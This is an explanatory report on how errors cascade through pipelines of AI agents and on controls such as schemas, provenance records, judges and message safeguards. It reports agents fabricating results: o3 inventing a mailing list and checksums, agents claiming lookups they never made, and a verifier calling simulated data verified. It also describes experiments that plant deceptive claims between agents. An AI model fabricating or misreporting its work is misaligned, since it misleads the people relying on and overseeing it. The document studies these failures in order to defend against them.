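# Catching errors in pipelines of AI agents: integrity checks, expert benchmarks, confidence scores and anomaly detection

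## How can one agent's mistake bring down a whole pipeline?

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting what comes next) running in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through tools such as a search engine or a database, observes the result and plans again. In a pipeline, several agents work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output as its input. Organisations divide work among agents for much the same reasons they divide it among staff. For example, one agent can have the instructions and permissions for reading documents, and another those for moving money. But later agents depend on what earlier ones wrote. If an earlier agent wrote something false, a later one can do its own part correctly and still deliver a wrong result.

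### One claim, three agents

An insurer might handle car claims with three agents. An extraction agent reads the papers a customer uploads and fills in a record with the policy number, date of the accident, amount and list of documents. An assessment agent compares the record with the policy and decides whether the insurer owes anything. A payment agent transfers the money. Each agent's work is called a stage, and the transfer of a result to the next agent is called a handoff. The software also keeps a trace, a full record of the messages, actions, observations and outputs in a run, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.

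Now suppose that a customer joined this insurer on 1 May. Her accident happened on 7 March, when another company insured her, and she wrote the date in the American format, as 03/07. The extraction agent enters 3 July. The assessment agent finds that the policy was in force on 3 July and approves the claim. The payment agent confirms that an approval exists and that the amounts match, and pays. The assessment and payment agents followed their instructions, and every field of the record holds a value of the right type, but the insurer has paid a claim that it did not owe. The file also contained the garage's invoice, dated 18 March, more than three months before the recorded accident date.

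Computer engineers divide such a mishap into a fault, an error and a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists these as the threats to a dependable system, and researchers have since applied the terms to agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines a fault as a possible cause of an error, an error as a deviation in the system's state, and a failure as a violation of what the service had to deliver. In the claim, the fault is an ambiguous date format and an agent with no instructions about it, the error is "3 July" in the record, and the failure is the payment.

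The distinction matters because an error does not always become a failure. If the assessment agent had opened the invoice, it could have corrected the date, and the customer would have received a correct refusal. But under the same paper's definition, an agent that discloses private data without authorisation has caused a safety failure even if the final answer is right.

Whether a problem counts as a failure or a fault depends on where one draws the system's boundary. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies these terms to agents that call outside tools, and treats a tool's failure as an external fault for the agent that called it. The same applies when one stage of a pipeline hands its output to the next. If the extraction stage delivers the wrong date, it has failed, and that failure is the fault that causes the assessment stage's error. An error cascade is a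 series of these steps, in which later stages accept an earlier stage's error and build on it.

A pipeline can also fail while meeting its specification. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, count this as a failure when the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. The payment agent matched an approval to an amount, as required, but its instructions did not cover whether the insurer owed the money.

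### The arithmetic of ten stages

Suppose a pipeline has ten stages, each stage is right 95% of the time, mistakes at different stages are independent, and no stage repairs an earlier mistake. The chance that all ten succeed is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. About four runs in ten therefore contain at least one error, even though each stage would probably seem reliable if tested alone. With twenty stages, only about 36% of runs have no errors. For the ten-stage pipeline to succeed 95% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

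The assumption that nobody repairs anything does a great deal of the work here. Let $p$ be the chance that a stage with correct input produces correct output, and $r$ the chance that a stage with wrong input puts the matter right. If $q_n$ is the probability that the work is correct after stage $n$, then

$$q_n = p\,q_{n-1} + r\,(1 - q_{n-1}), \qquad q_0 = 1.$$

With $r = 0$ this is the plain multiplication above, and a long enough pipeline almost always fails. With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.2$, so that each stage repairs one inherited error in five, the ten-stage pipeline ends correctly in about 81% of runs, and adding more stages never takes this below 80%. Without repair, each stage's error rate would have to fall from 5% to 2% to do as well. But if checking their inputs also leads agents to spoil some correct work, and $p$ drops to 0.93, the ten-stage pipeline ends correctly in 75% of runs.

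Real mistakes are not independent either. A blurred scan or an unusual policy can cause several agents to err in the same run. This leaves more runs free of errors than the multiplication predicts. In the extreme case, all ten agents err on the same one run in twenty, and the other nineteen runs have no errors. But correlated errors also lower $r$, because the agent that might have caught the mistake tends to make it too.

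The formula also treats every error as equally serious and permanent. A wrong date can have no effect if no later decision uses it, or it can determine the outcome of the whole claim. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain in which each agent receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs. It summarises the chain in one ratio, which is below one if the errors shrank along the way, near one if they persisted, and above one if they grew.

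Errors can also become harder to see as they pass through a pipeline. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studies financial analysis pipelines in which a researcher agent passes its text to an analyst, then a writer, then a reviewer. Each agent sees only its predecessor's text, with no source documents and no record of where a figure came from. A false number that anyone could have looked up becomes a confident sentence about a company's prospects two stages later. Errors in these pipelines were more likely to escape detection at each later handoff, so $r$ in the formula falls along the way. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the same loss in agents that summarise their own notes. After enough summaries, the conclusion remains but the reasons for it are gone, and the next agent takes it as given. The sixty per cent figure is useful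 as a warning about multiplication, but it is a poor forecast for any particular system.

### What makes a pipeline prone to cascades

Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, has published two reports on this problem for organisations, with support from the Australian government. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) begins with the mistake that starts a cascade. Language models have uneven abilities, so one may analyse a market well but misread a simple chart. Small changes in wording can alter their output, and because they sample at random, the same input can produce different results. They also lose track of earlier instructions in long interactions. Someone who judges an agent as they would a colleague will therefore not anticipate where it goes wrong.

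Their hypothetical example follows a manufacturer with four agents. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as 105K. A procurement agent then orders material for 105,000 units at rush prices. A planning agent sees the forecast and the incoming material, so it takes workers off other products and books overtime. A logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and extra warehouse space. The mistake becomes more expensive to undo at each stage, even though the number stays the same, because each agent makes further commitments based on it. The material on order also seems to confirm the forecast to the planning agent, but that order was based on the same misread chart.

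*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., August 2026) lists three conditions that make such "cascading reliability failures" more likely.

- Natural-language handoffs. When agents pass free text to one another, there are more ways to express an erroneous output that looks valid.
- Shared base models. Agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots, so the receiving agent is less able to correct what it receives.
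- No check of the overall task. Each agent does its own piece, and nobody compares the final output with what the user originally asked for.

A table in the same report links cascades to a fourth condition, conformity bias, in which models trained to be agreeable tend to go along with other agents' earlier conclusions.

The report then lists six controls, four of which act before a failure. An organisation can consider whether a fixed sequence of model calls would do instead of autonomous agents, although errors can cascade through fixed sequences too, according to the 2025 report. It can verify the final output against the user's original request. It can audit which agents share a model, training data or prompts, and diversify them. It can also require structured handoffs, in which an agent fills in the fields of a set form. The other two controls act after something has gone wrong. One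 is anomaly detection on the outputs of intermediate stages, using either fixed rules or a judge (a model that assesses another agent's output). The other is rollback, which restores the agents to an earlier saved state.

Reid and colleagues rate structured handoffs among the most effective of these measures. In their example, an employee asks a chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. When the chatbot passes the request on as free text, the departure city is missing, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive flying business class from head office. When the chatbot uses a form instead, the booking agent sees that the departure field is empty and asks. Their rating seems right for cases like this, where a value is missing, but a form alone would not have caught the error in the insurance claim, where every field was filled in and one was false.

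The report ran no experiments. It draws on published studies and conversations with firms, and it presents the controls as a set of options from which each organisation has to choose. The conversations offer some reassurance, because as of mid-2026 the firms rarely connected agents across different business functions on purpose. Where they did run stages in sequence, such as a router passing a customer's query to a specialist agent, they typically passed along the full original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. *The Hallucination Snowball* describes the opposite practice as the norm. It and the Gradient Institute report probably cover different systems, and the difference matters when estimating risk because an agent that can still open the invoice has a chance to notice the date.

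### The list of 93 people

The best-known real case of a spreading error comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. The agents share a group chat and files, but each has its own computer and memory. In mid-2025, agents built on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were organising an event for an audience of 100.

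AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how the o3 agent invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". All four agents then spent four days trying to recover its contents, although several humans told them repeatedly that the list had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised and that may contain inaccuracies, adds that o3 reported checksums (numerical fingerprints) for files that did not exist. An organiser eventually told the agents how a related belief about lost sign-ups had started: "one of you hallucinated that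 and then you all recorded it to your memory".

In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky puts the loss at more than eight hours for every agent, or about four days at two hours of running time a day. She attributes the spread to sycophantic agreement, while the earlier account stresses that the other agents took o3's statements at face value and wrote them into memory. Both may be true, but they call for different remedies, since an agent more willing to disagree would still have found the file in the shared folder. Reid and colleagues, who retell the case, suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. Such a provenance record would have shown that Sonnet had created the file rather than found it.

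The case also suggests that using a mix of models is not enough to stop an error from spreading, since the agents came from three companies and the false belief reached all of them. Human correction did not work immediately either, because four memories and a file name contradicted it.

A single episode is limited evidence. The Village has no fixed sequence of stages, so the error spread through shared files and memories, which only resembles a cascade in a pipeline. Each model had one running copy with one history, and Tekofsky herself calls the Village an existence proof, not a controlled experiment. The models are also old by now. The organisers eventually removed o3, and Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2, which joined later in 2025, had not invented resources in that way. But in the last months of 2025, Claude agents still tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained made-up claims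 about partnerships with charities or about the use of a game.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which minor inaccuracies develop into a false consensus across the system. The controls against this differ mainly in what they compare an output with.

- An integrity check tests a stage's output before the next stage may use it, for example by comparing the date of an accident with the date of the repair.
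- Review by a second model has a judge read the output, ideally together with the original documents.
- An expert benchmark supplies answers, ranges or ratings from human specialists, against which the pipeline can compare an intermediate conclusion.
- Reported confidence is the probability of being right that an agent states for its own output, and a pipeline can send the doubtful cases to a person.
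- Passing that confidence along with the result lets a later agent treat a shaky date differently from a certain one.
- Anomaly detection flags outputs or runs that depart from a normal pattern, such as an assessment that an agent finished without opening a single document.
- Recovery procedures determine whether the pipeline retries, rolls back, stops or calls a human once one of these controls has raised a flag.

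## Where do errors start, and how do they grow between agents?

The controls worth building depend on where errors enter a run, whether anything in the run contradicts them, and what later agents do with them. Some researchers have used the records of failed runs to trace each failure back to the first mistake. Others have planted a known error in a working system and followed it from agent to agent.

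### Ninety-five failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Wang, Wen and colleagues at Villanova University, examines 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which teams of agents tried to answer research questions. In 29 of the 88, the team was Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. The other 59 used CaptainAgent, a framework in which a manager agent puts together a group of "experts" for each question. The collection dates from 2025, so newer models have since replaced the ones these agents used.

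For each run, the researchers recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. They also noted which agents reused the wrong result, whether anything in the trace contradicted it, and how the agents responded.

The errors tended to start early. In the Who&When runs, the median starting point was 18% of the way through, or around step six of a 33-step run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run, so most of the work came after the mistake, and much of that work relied on it.

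In 40 of the 95 runs (42%), an agent made a wrong decision although it had adequate information. In 25 (26%), an agent made something up, such as reporting a lookup it had never performed or giving a tool a placeholder instead of a real value, after which the tool reported success. In ten (11%), an agent misread or dropped something in its input, as the insurer's extraction agent did when it misread a date. These input errors went the most steps before causing a failure, with a median of 8.5 compared with five for fabrications, though ten cases is a small sample. There were also ten CaptainAgent runs in which the manager passed on a garbled or substituted task, so the group worked on the wrong question.

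The finding most relevant to controls is that agents usually failed to act on evidence of an error. In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained a message or observation that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the affected gyms as verified. These 60 runs are 88% of those with contradicting evidence.

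Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), and in 14 more an agent only expressed doubt. The agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong state. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in a different form.

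The sample contains only failed runs, so it excludes any run that succeeded after an agent noticed contradicting evidence and corrected the mistake. The 88% therefore does not measure how often agents overlook evidence in general. The finding that no response removed the wrong state is also nearly true by definition, because a fault that an agent had fully removed could hardly count as the one that led to the failure.

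The study itself contains signs that agents sometimes repair errors. Human annotators had already marked a "decisive" mistake in each Who&When run, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 37 of 88 runs, the Villanova researchers placed the origin earlier than the marked step, usually because the plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. They placed it later in 11 runs, and in most of those the agents had repaired the marked mistake but a different one caused the failure.

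### Which controls would have reached these failures?

The researchers also judged which kinds of control could have detected the fault in each run and acted on it. Several kinds could qualify for the same run, but only one counted as the most direct. The table lists the eight kinds that qualified in at least a fifth of the runs.

| Control | What it does | Would have reached | Most direct control in |
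|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads the evidence that the working agent did not use | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task contract | Fixes the task and its limits at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Re-checking the environment | Compares a belief with the actual state of things before an agent acts on it | 43% | 17 runs |
| Stopping rule | Ends a run that has stalled or should be over | 40% | 14 runs |
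| Provenance | Records where each stored fact came from | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | Has a person look at the work | 33% | 0 runs |
| Runtime policy | Restricts what an agent may do during the run | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | Compare an output with a known requirement | 21% | 8 runs |

An independent judge could address the most failures, but recording where each claim came from (provenance) is most often the direct remedy. The failures it would remedy are mainly fabrications, which a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected. Returning an agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs, because the fault often lay in a plan or instruction that the agent would have followed again.

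The percentages are best treated as rough, because "would have reached" is a judgement about a finished trace and nobody re-ran the agents with the control in place. The annotator also knew that the run had failed and could look for the reason, whereas a judge in a live pipeline would not know this. Such a judge will also sometimes flag correct work as wrong, and a sample of failed runs can't show how often.

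Moreover, the annotator was a language model, a separate instance of Anthropic's Claude. It read each trace following a written protocol and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the runs. The researchers report no check by human annotators who used the same protocol. Instead, they compare Claude's labels with the older human ones. The step Claude marked as the error's origin fell within one step of the human's decisive step in 59% of runs, and in 45% of the longer Magentic-One runs. The two labels mark different things, so one would not expect a perfect match, but these figures still leave considerable room for error in the individual categories.

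Errors can also enter through the software around the agents, and a pipeline that inspects only what agents write would miss them. The researchers searched the text of all 184 Who&When runs, a method that does not depend on the annotator, and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the program that runs the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of these.

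### What a failure label leaves out

Studies of failed runs label symptoms more often than they trace where the errors began. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known set of labels, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three groups.

- System design issues, such as disobeying the task specification, repeating steps or not knowing when to stop.
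- Misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task or acting against one's own stated reasoning.
- Task verification, which covers stopping too early, checking too little and checking wrongly.

Human experts developed the taxonomy from about 150 traces and refined the definitions until they applied them consistently, reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Cemri and colleagues then gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some examples. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is more informative here because most failure modes are absent from most runs, so an annotator that always answered "absent" would also match the experts quite often. On this evidence the model is a usable annotator, though it agreed with the experts somewhat less than they agreed with one another.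 Cemri and colleagues used it to label more than 1,600 traces.

A MAST label describes what went wrong on the surface. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the annotator assigned MAST modes to the same 95 runs and marked 44 of them as "incorrect verification". Those 44 failures started with 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six corrupted handoffs, four misread observations and two defective briefs. A better verifier might have helped in all of them, but the information it needed would have depended on the cause. It needs the source of the claimed fact to catch a fabrication, and the user's original question to catch a corrupted handoff. An organisation that counts its failures by MAST mode will learn that its verifier is weak, but not what information the verifier needs.

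### The 17-fold figure

Neither study measures how much an error grows between agents. Writers on multi-agent systems often quote a figure of 17-fold for this growth. It comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Google and MIT study that compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5.

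In an "independent" team, three agents each work on the task alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In a "centralised" team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results before combining them. In a "decentralised" team, the agents debate one another. A "hybrid" team has an orchestrator, but its agents also send some messages directly to each other. None of the four is a fixed sequence of stages, which limits what we can learn about pipelines from the results.

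Kim and colleagues report two measures of error amplification. The task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's failure rate. The trace-level measure, which produces the famous factor of 17.2, is meant to capture the extra computational work that arises when coordination between agents fails. They estimate it through "execution-trace token analysis" of the text that agents produced during the runs. They describe sorting this text into parts unique to one agent, parts that agents share and parts that contradict each other, but they do not explain in the main text how this yields a factor of 17.2.

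The table shows both measures. The last column is simple arithmetic from the mean success rates.

| Structure | Trace-level amplification | Mean success | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 0.466 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 0.370 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 0.477 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 0.452 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 0.463 | 1.01 |

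Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. That difference matters, but the ratio is far below the "amplification" of 17. For the other team structures the ratio is close to one, and decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent despite an "amplification" of 7.8.

The researchers also found that the trace-level factor did not help predict performance once they accounted for other features of the team and task. The estimated effect was tiny and had the wrong sign, with a p-value of 0.658, meaning that an association at least this strong would appear about two times in three if there were no true effect. A related term suggested that amplification does more harm on tasks where a single agent already does well (p = 0.022), but it was no longer significant after correction for the number of effects tested.

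This null result is fairly weak evidence. The factor has only five values, one for each structure, and the researchers applied the same five to every benchmark. A regression can hardly separate such a factor from everything else that differs between the structures. So the study does not show that error amplification is harmless, but it also does not support using 17.2 to predict how much more often a system will fail.

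A more basic problem with applying the number to pipelines is that the independent agents exchange no messages, so one agent's mistake cannot mislead another. The mistake can only pass uncorrected into the combined output. The 17.2 therefore does not measure how errors grow from handoff to handoff. The penalty may also vary between models. When the researchers tried newer models on a web research benchmark, independent teams using GPT-5.2 did 22% worse than a single agent, but teams using Gemini 3.0 Pro did 11% better and teams using Gemini 3.0 Flash did 6% better.

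Another result from the same study seems more relevant to pipelines. On PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. In the traces, a single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the material and crafting the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting was needed, and used much of its limited budget on messages. This suggests that splitting sequential work between agents can greatly reduce performance even if no error spreads.

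### How a false claim spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues track how one false claim spreads through a team of agents, checking at each round which ones have adopted it. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it does not count.

The model borrows from the study of epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim at round $t$. Two numbers govern what happens next. The first, $\beta$, is the chance that reading one agent that has adopted the claim makes the reader adopt it too. The second, $\delta$, is the chance that an agent drops the claim again, for instance because it corrects itself. If $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose output agent $i$ reads, then

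$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it. The second covers agents that do not hold it yet, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that they adopt it from at least one of the outputs they read. Each additional output containing the claim raises this chance. If $\beta$ is 0.593 and a reviewer reads three documents containing the claim, the chance that it adopts the claim is $1-0.407^3$, or about 93%. The model treats these as three independent chances, even when all three documents repeat the same source.

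To find out when a small error will grow, the researchers look at the start of the process, when few agents hold the claim. The equation then becomes approximately linear,

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \bigl((1-\delta)I + \beta A\bigr)\,\mathbf{s}(t),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A$ is a table of who reads whom, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. The growth rate depends on the spectral radius of $A$, written $\rho(A)$, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Roughly speaking, it is the factor by which the number of routes through the network grows with each further step. The claim spreads at first if

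$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta,$$

that is, if agents pick it up faster than they drop it. For five agents that all read one another, $\rho(A)$ is 4. For a hub that exchanges messages with four workers it is 2.

For a strictly one-way pipeline, it is 0, because every route ends at the last stage and so there are no routes beyond a certain length. The left side of the inequality is then zero for any value of $\beta$, and the test predicts that no error will ever spread. This is true however many earlier documents each agent reads.

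The researchers' own data show why this is the wrong test for a pipeline. They planted a meaningless codeword in a one-way chain of five agents and counted which agents repeated it, and the codeword reached a final coverage of 0.92. The mathematics is correct, but it describes sustained growth in networks with loops, where an error can return to an agent that has already passed it on. A pipeline can fail without such growth, because one wrong value only has to survive until the last stage. Xie and colleagues describe the indicator as a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk, though they do not single out this case.

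For a pipeline, it is more useful to know the probability $\beta$ that an agent accepts what it receives. If each agent reads only its predecessor's output, reads it once, and never drops a claim it has adopted, a claim survives $k$ handoffs with probability $\beta^k$. With the value of 0.92 estimated for the chain in the experiment, this gives 72% after four handoffs and 47% after the nine handoffs of a ten-stage pipeline. Coverage in the experiment was higher, probably because the chain ran for five rounds, which gave later agents several chances to pick up the codeword. Copying a codeword is different from believing a false statement, so these values of $\beta$ may not apply to real errors.

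### Predicting the damage from each agent's behaviour

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that avoids this failure, called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA). It measures how each agent responds to a disturbance in its input, then combines these responses along the actual workflow.

The researchers run the same task twice, once as normal and once with an error added. A separate model, the observer, compares the two runs and scores how much the inputs and outputs of each agent differ. It can score several kinds of problem separately, including factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the source and irrelevance to the task. From many such pairs, REPA estimates two tables of coefficients for each agent $v$:

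$$x_v^{\text{in}} \approx A_v f_v, \qquad x_v^{\text{out}} \approx M_v\, x_v^{\text{in}}.$$

Here $f_v$ collects the differences that arrive from the original error and from earlier agents. The table $A_v$ (different from the table $A$ above) turns these into a difference in what agent $v$ reads, and $M_v$ turns that into a difference in what it writes. To predict the effect on the final answer, REPA multiplies the coefficients along each route from the error to the answer, then adds the products. If agents take turns in a loop, REPA counts each turn as a separate step, so every route ends and the sum is finite.

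If a chain of three agents has only one kind of error and REPA coefficients of 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5, the final difference is 0.48 times the original. The first agent dampens the error, the second enlarges it and the third halves it. *Hallucination Cascade* would reduce this to a single ratio showing whether errors grew or shrank over the chain. That ratio is easier to report and would be enough to compare two finished pipelines, but REPA's separate coefficients are more useful for repairing one because they show which agent enlarged the error.

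Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B), six kinds of workflow and ten sets of questions. They compared the predicted effect of an added error with the measured effect across experimental conditions. The rank correlation averaged 0.84, against 0.47 for a direct regression. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that REPA ranked every condition correctly from least to most affected. REPA is therefore fairly good at identifying which set-ups are more vulnerable to an added error, at least for these models.

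The method predicts the difference between two runs rather than the probability of a wrong answer, so it can't necessarily forecast how often a pipeline will fail. The difference could even reflect a correction, so the observer has to score the severity of errors separately to distinguish errors from corrections. The measurements also have to come from pairs of runs in which someone has planted an error, which is more work than most organisations put into testing.

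The diagnosis seems useful in practice. Giving retrieved documents to the agent that REPA had identified as weak raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval, while using 16% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes, and a rough measure of cost). Because the comparison is with no retrieval, the gain reflects both the documents and the choice of agent to receive them.

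### Did the errors grow, shrink or disappear?

All three happened, and the outcome depended a good deal on where the error entered and how it was worded. Xie and colleagues tested six popular frameworks by placing a plausible but outdated notice in the instructions of the first or central agent. By the end, every agent had adopted it in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% had in the sixth, LangChain. Some of these teams included a reviewer, which also adopted the notice. The error grew only in the sense that more agents held the claim, which did not itself become more wrong.

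Errors that started with a worker agent mostly did not spread. When the researchers planted the notice with a worker instead of the coordinator, infection fell from 100% to 10% in LangGraph and to 16% in CrewAI. The coordinator passes on only some of what workers report, so a worker's mistake may never reach the other agents. In a pipeline, the nearest equivalent of the coordinator is probably an early stage whose output every later stage reads.

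Wording made an even larger difference. The researchers also inserted false claims into messages between agents and checked whether the final product contained them. Plainly stated claims almost never got through, except in one combination of framework and task, where 47% did. Similar claims made to look legitimate got through in 77% to 100% of runs in most frameworks. An accidental error by an upstream agent may be more like the second case, since it arrives in the normal format from the agent assigned to supply the information. This is conjecture, because the experiment tested only deliberate deception.

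Some errors also became less common because another agent checked the work. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, agents failed to take account of something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline. The rate was 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent teams. Numerical errors fell less, from 20.9% to 24.1% of cases at baseline to 18.3% in centralised teams. They rose to 26.4% in hybrid teams, where rounding errors passed from agent to agent.

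Factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% across team structures with some form of checking, but those teams solved about as many tasks as a single agent. This may be because checking uses up effort that would otherwise go into the task. Centralised teams took almost 28 turns per task, compared with seven for single agents.

### A safeguard between the agents

If agents readily adopt what they read, one defense is to stop false claims before they reach other agents. Xie and colleagues built a safeguard that sits between the agents and handles each message in four steps.

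1. It splits the message into single claims, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.
2. A small language model compares each claim with a record of claims that the system has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass, and claims that contradict it do not.
3. Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts count as uncertain. In the fastest mode, the safeguard forwards them with a warning and keeps them out of the confirmed record. A balanced mode looks for outside evidence if the claim comes from an influential agent, and a strict mode does so for every uncertain claim.
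4. If any claim has failed, the safeguard returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a set number of attempts it removes the offending claim and lets the rest through.

The final product was free of the planted claim in 89% of runs in the fastest mode, 93% in the balanced mode and 94% in the strict mode. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, it was free of the claim in 32% of runs.

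The 89% is an average over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the false claim, including a plain version that rarely succeeds even without the safeguard. For the two deceptive versions alone, the average is about 86%. The lowest single result was 58%, in LangGraph. In MetaGPT, the only one of the three frameworks that works as a chain, the fastest mode kept 85% to 100% of runs clean. The researchers built the reference knowledge themselves, and the safeguard would presumably do less well on claims that have no such reference.

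Keeping errors out is also of little use if the pipeline never finishes. Two rival safeguards, one that blocks suspicious messages and one that restricts which agent may act next, kept the planted claim out of 79% and 76% of runs. But they interrupted so much of the work that only 11% and 16% of runs produced a clean, usable result. The new safeguard produced one in 88% of runs in its fastest mode. That mode used about 21,000 tokens per clean, usable result, compared with 13,000 for self-review and 58,000 for the strict mode.

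The researchers then removed parts of the strict version to see which ones mattered. Without the step that blocks a message and sends it back, only 3% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2% with no safeguard. This version still examined every claim and used more tokens than any other reduced version, but the downstream agents read the false claims and built on them.

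## What can an integrity check at each handoff catch?

In ordinary computing, an integrity check confirms that a file has not changed or lost any data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that an item in a pipeline's memory can be intact and still wrong, so agents need more than that. Checks at a handoff range from the simplest, which look only at the form of a stage's output, to the most demanding, which compare its meaning with the outside world or the user's request. For each kind of check, the table gives one error it would catch in the insurer's pipeline and one it would miss.

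| Check | What it tests | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Every field is present and has the right type | The accident date is missing | The date is 3 July instead of 7 March |
| Ranges and totals | Values lie within limits and agree with one another | The accident comes after its own repair | An agent omits an item from both the list of costs and the total |
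| Executable tests | Code gives the right answer on known cases | The payout formula ignores the customer's own share | The formula fails for a type of policy that nobody tested |
| Provenance | Every stored claim points to a source | "The customer confirmed the date", with no record of a call | "3 July", with a link to the form that reads 03/07 |
| Re-checking the environment | A belief matches the current state of things | The customer has cancelled the policy since an agent last looked | A bank account is in the customer file because another agent entered it there by mistake |
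| Original task | The result answers the user's request | An agent assesses a theft claim as a collision | The request listed two conditions and the agents' copy has only one |

### Schemas and missing fields

A schema formally specifies which fields a record must have and whether each holds a number, a date or text. A program can compare an output with its schema using very little computation and stop the handoff if a field is empty.

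Wrong values in the right format pass this check, and they can cause many errors. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) ran the same tasks twice, once normally and once with one wrong but schema-valid value in the agent's first tool call. The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, and 286 of the 516 runs that had been right became wrong. In 157 of those 286, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which is now old.

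Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested free-text tool instructions against schemas, with and without structured error messages. The schemas reduced malformed calls but not well-formed calls with the wrong content. This was a small pilot with one open model, which completed no tasks under any condition, so it cannot show whether fewer malformed calls lead to better results.

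Strict formats may make some errors more common. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) cites earlier evidence that they can increase both the number of valid outputs and the number that are valid but wrong. One plausible reason is that a model that has to fill in a field will put something there even if it doesn't know the answer. A form that accepts "unknown" at least lets the agent show that information is missing.

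### Values that have to agree

A record can also contradict itself, its source or the organisation's rules. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a commercial system that compares each handoff with a file of contract terms, limits and approved identities, using fixed rules and no language model. In simulated pipelines, the system caught one product at three prices (€27.99, €21.99 and €19.99), a customer number that changed between stages, and an insurance payout of €1,310 where the policy terms gave €810.

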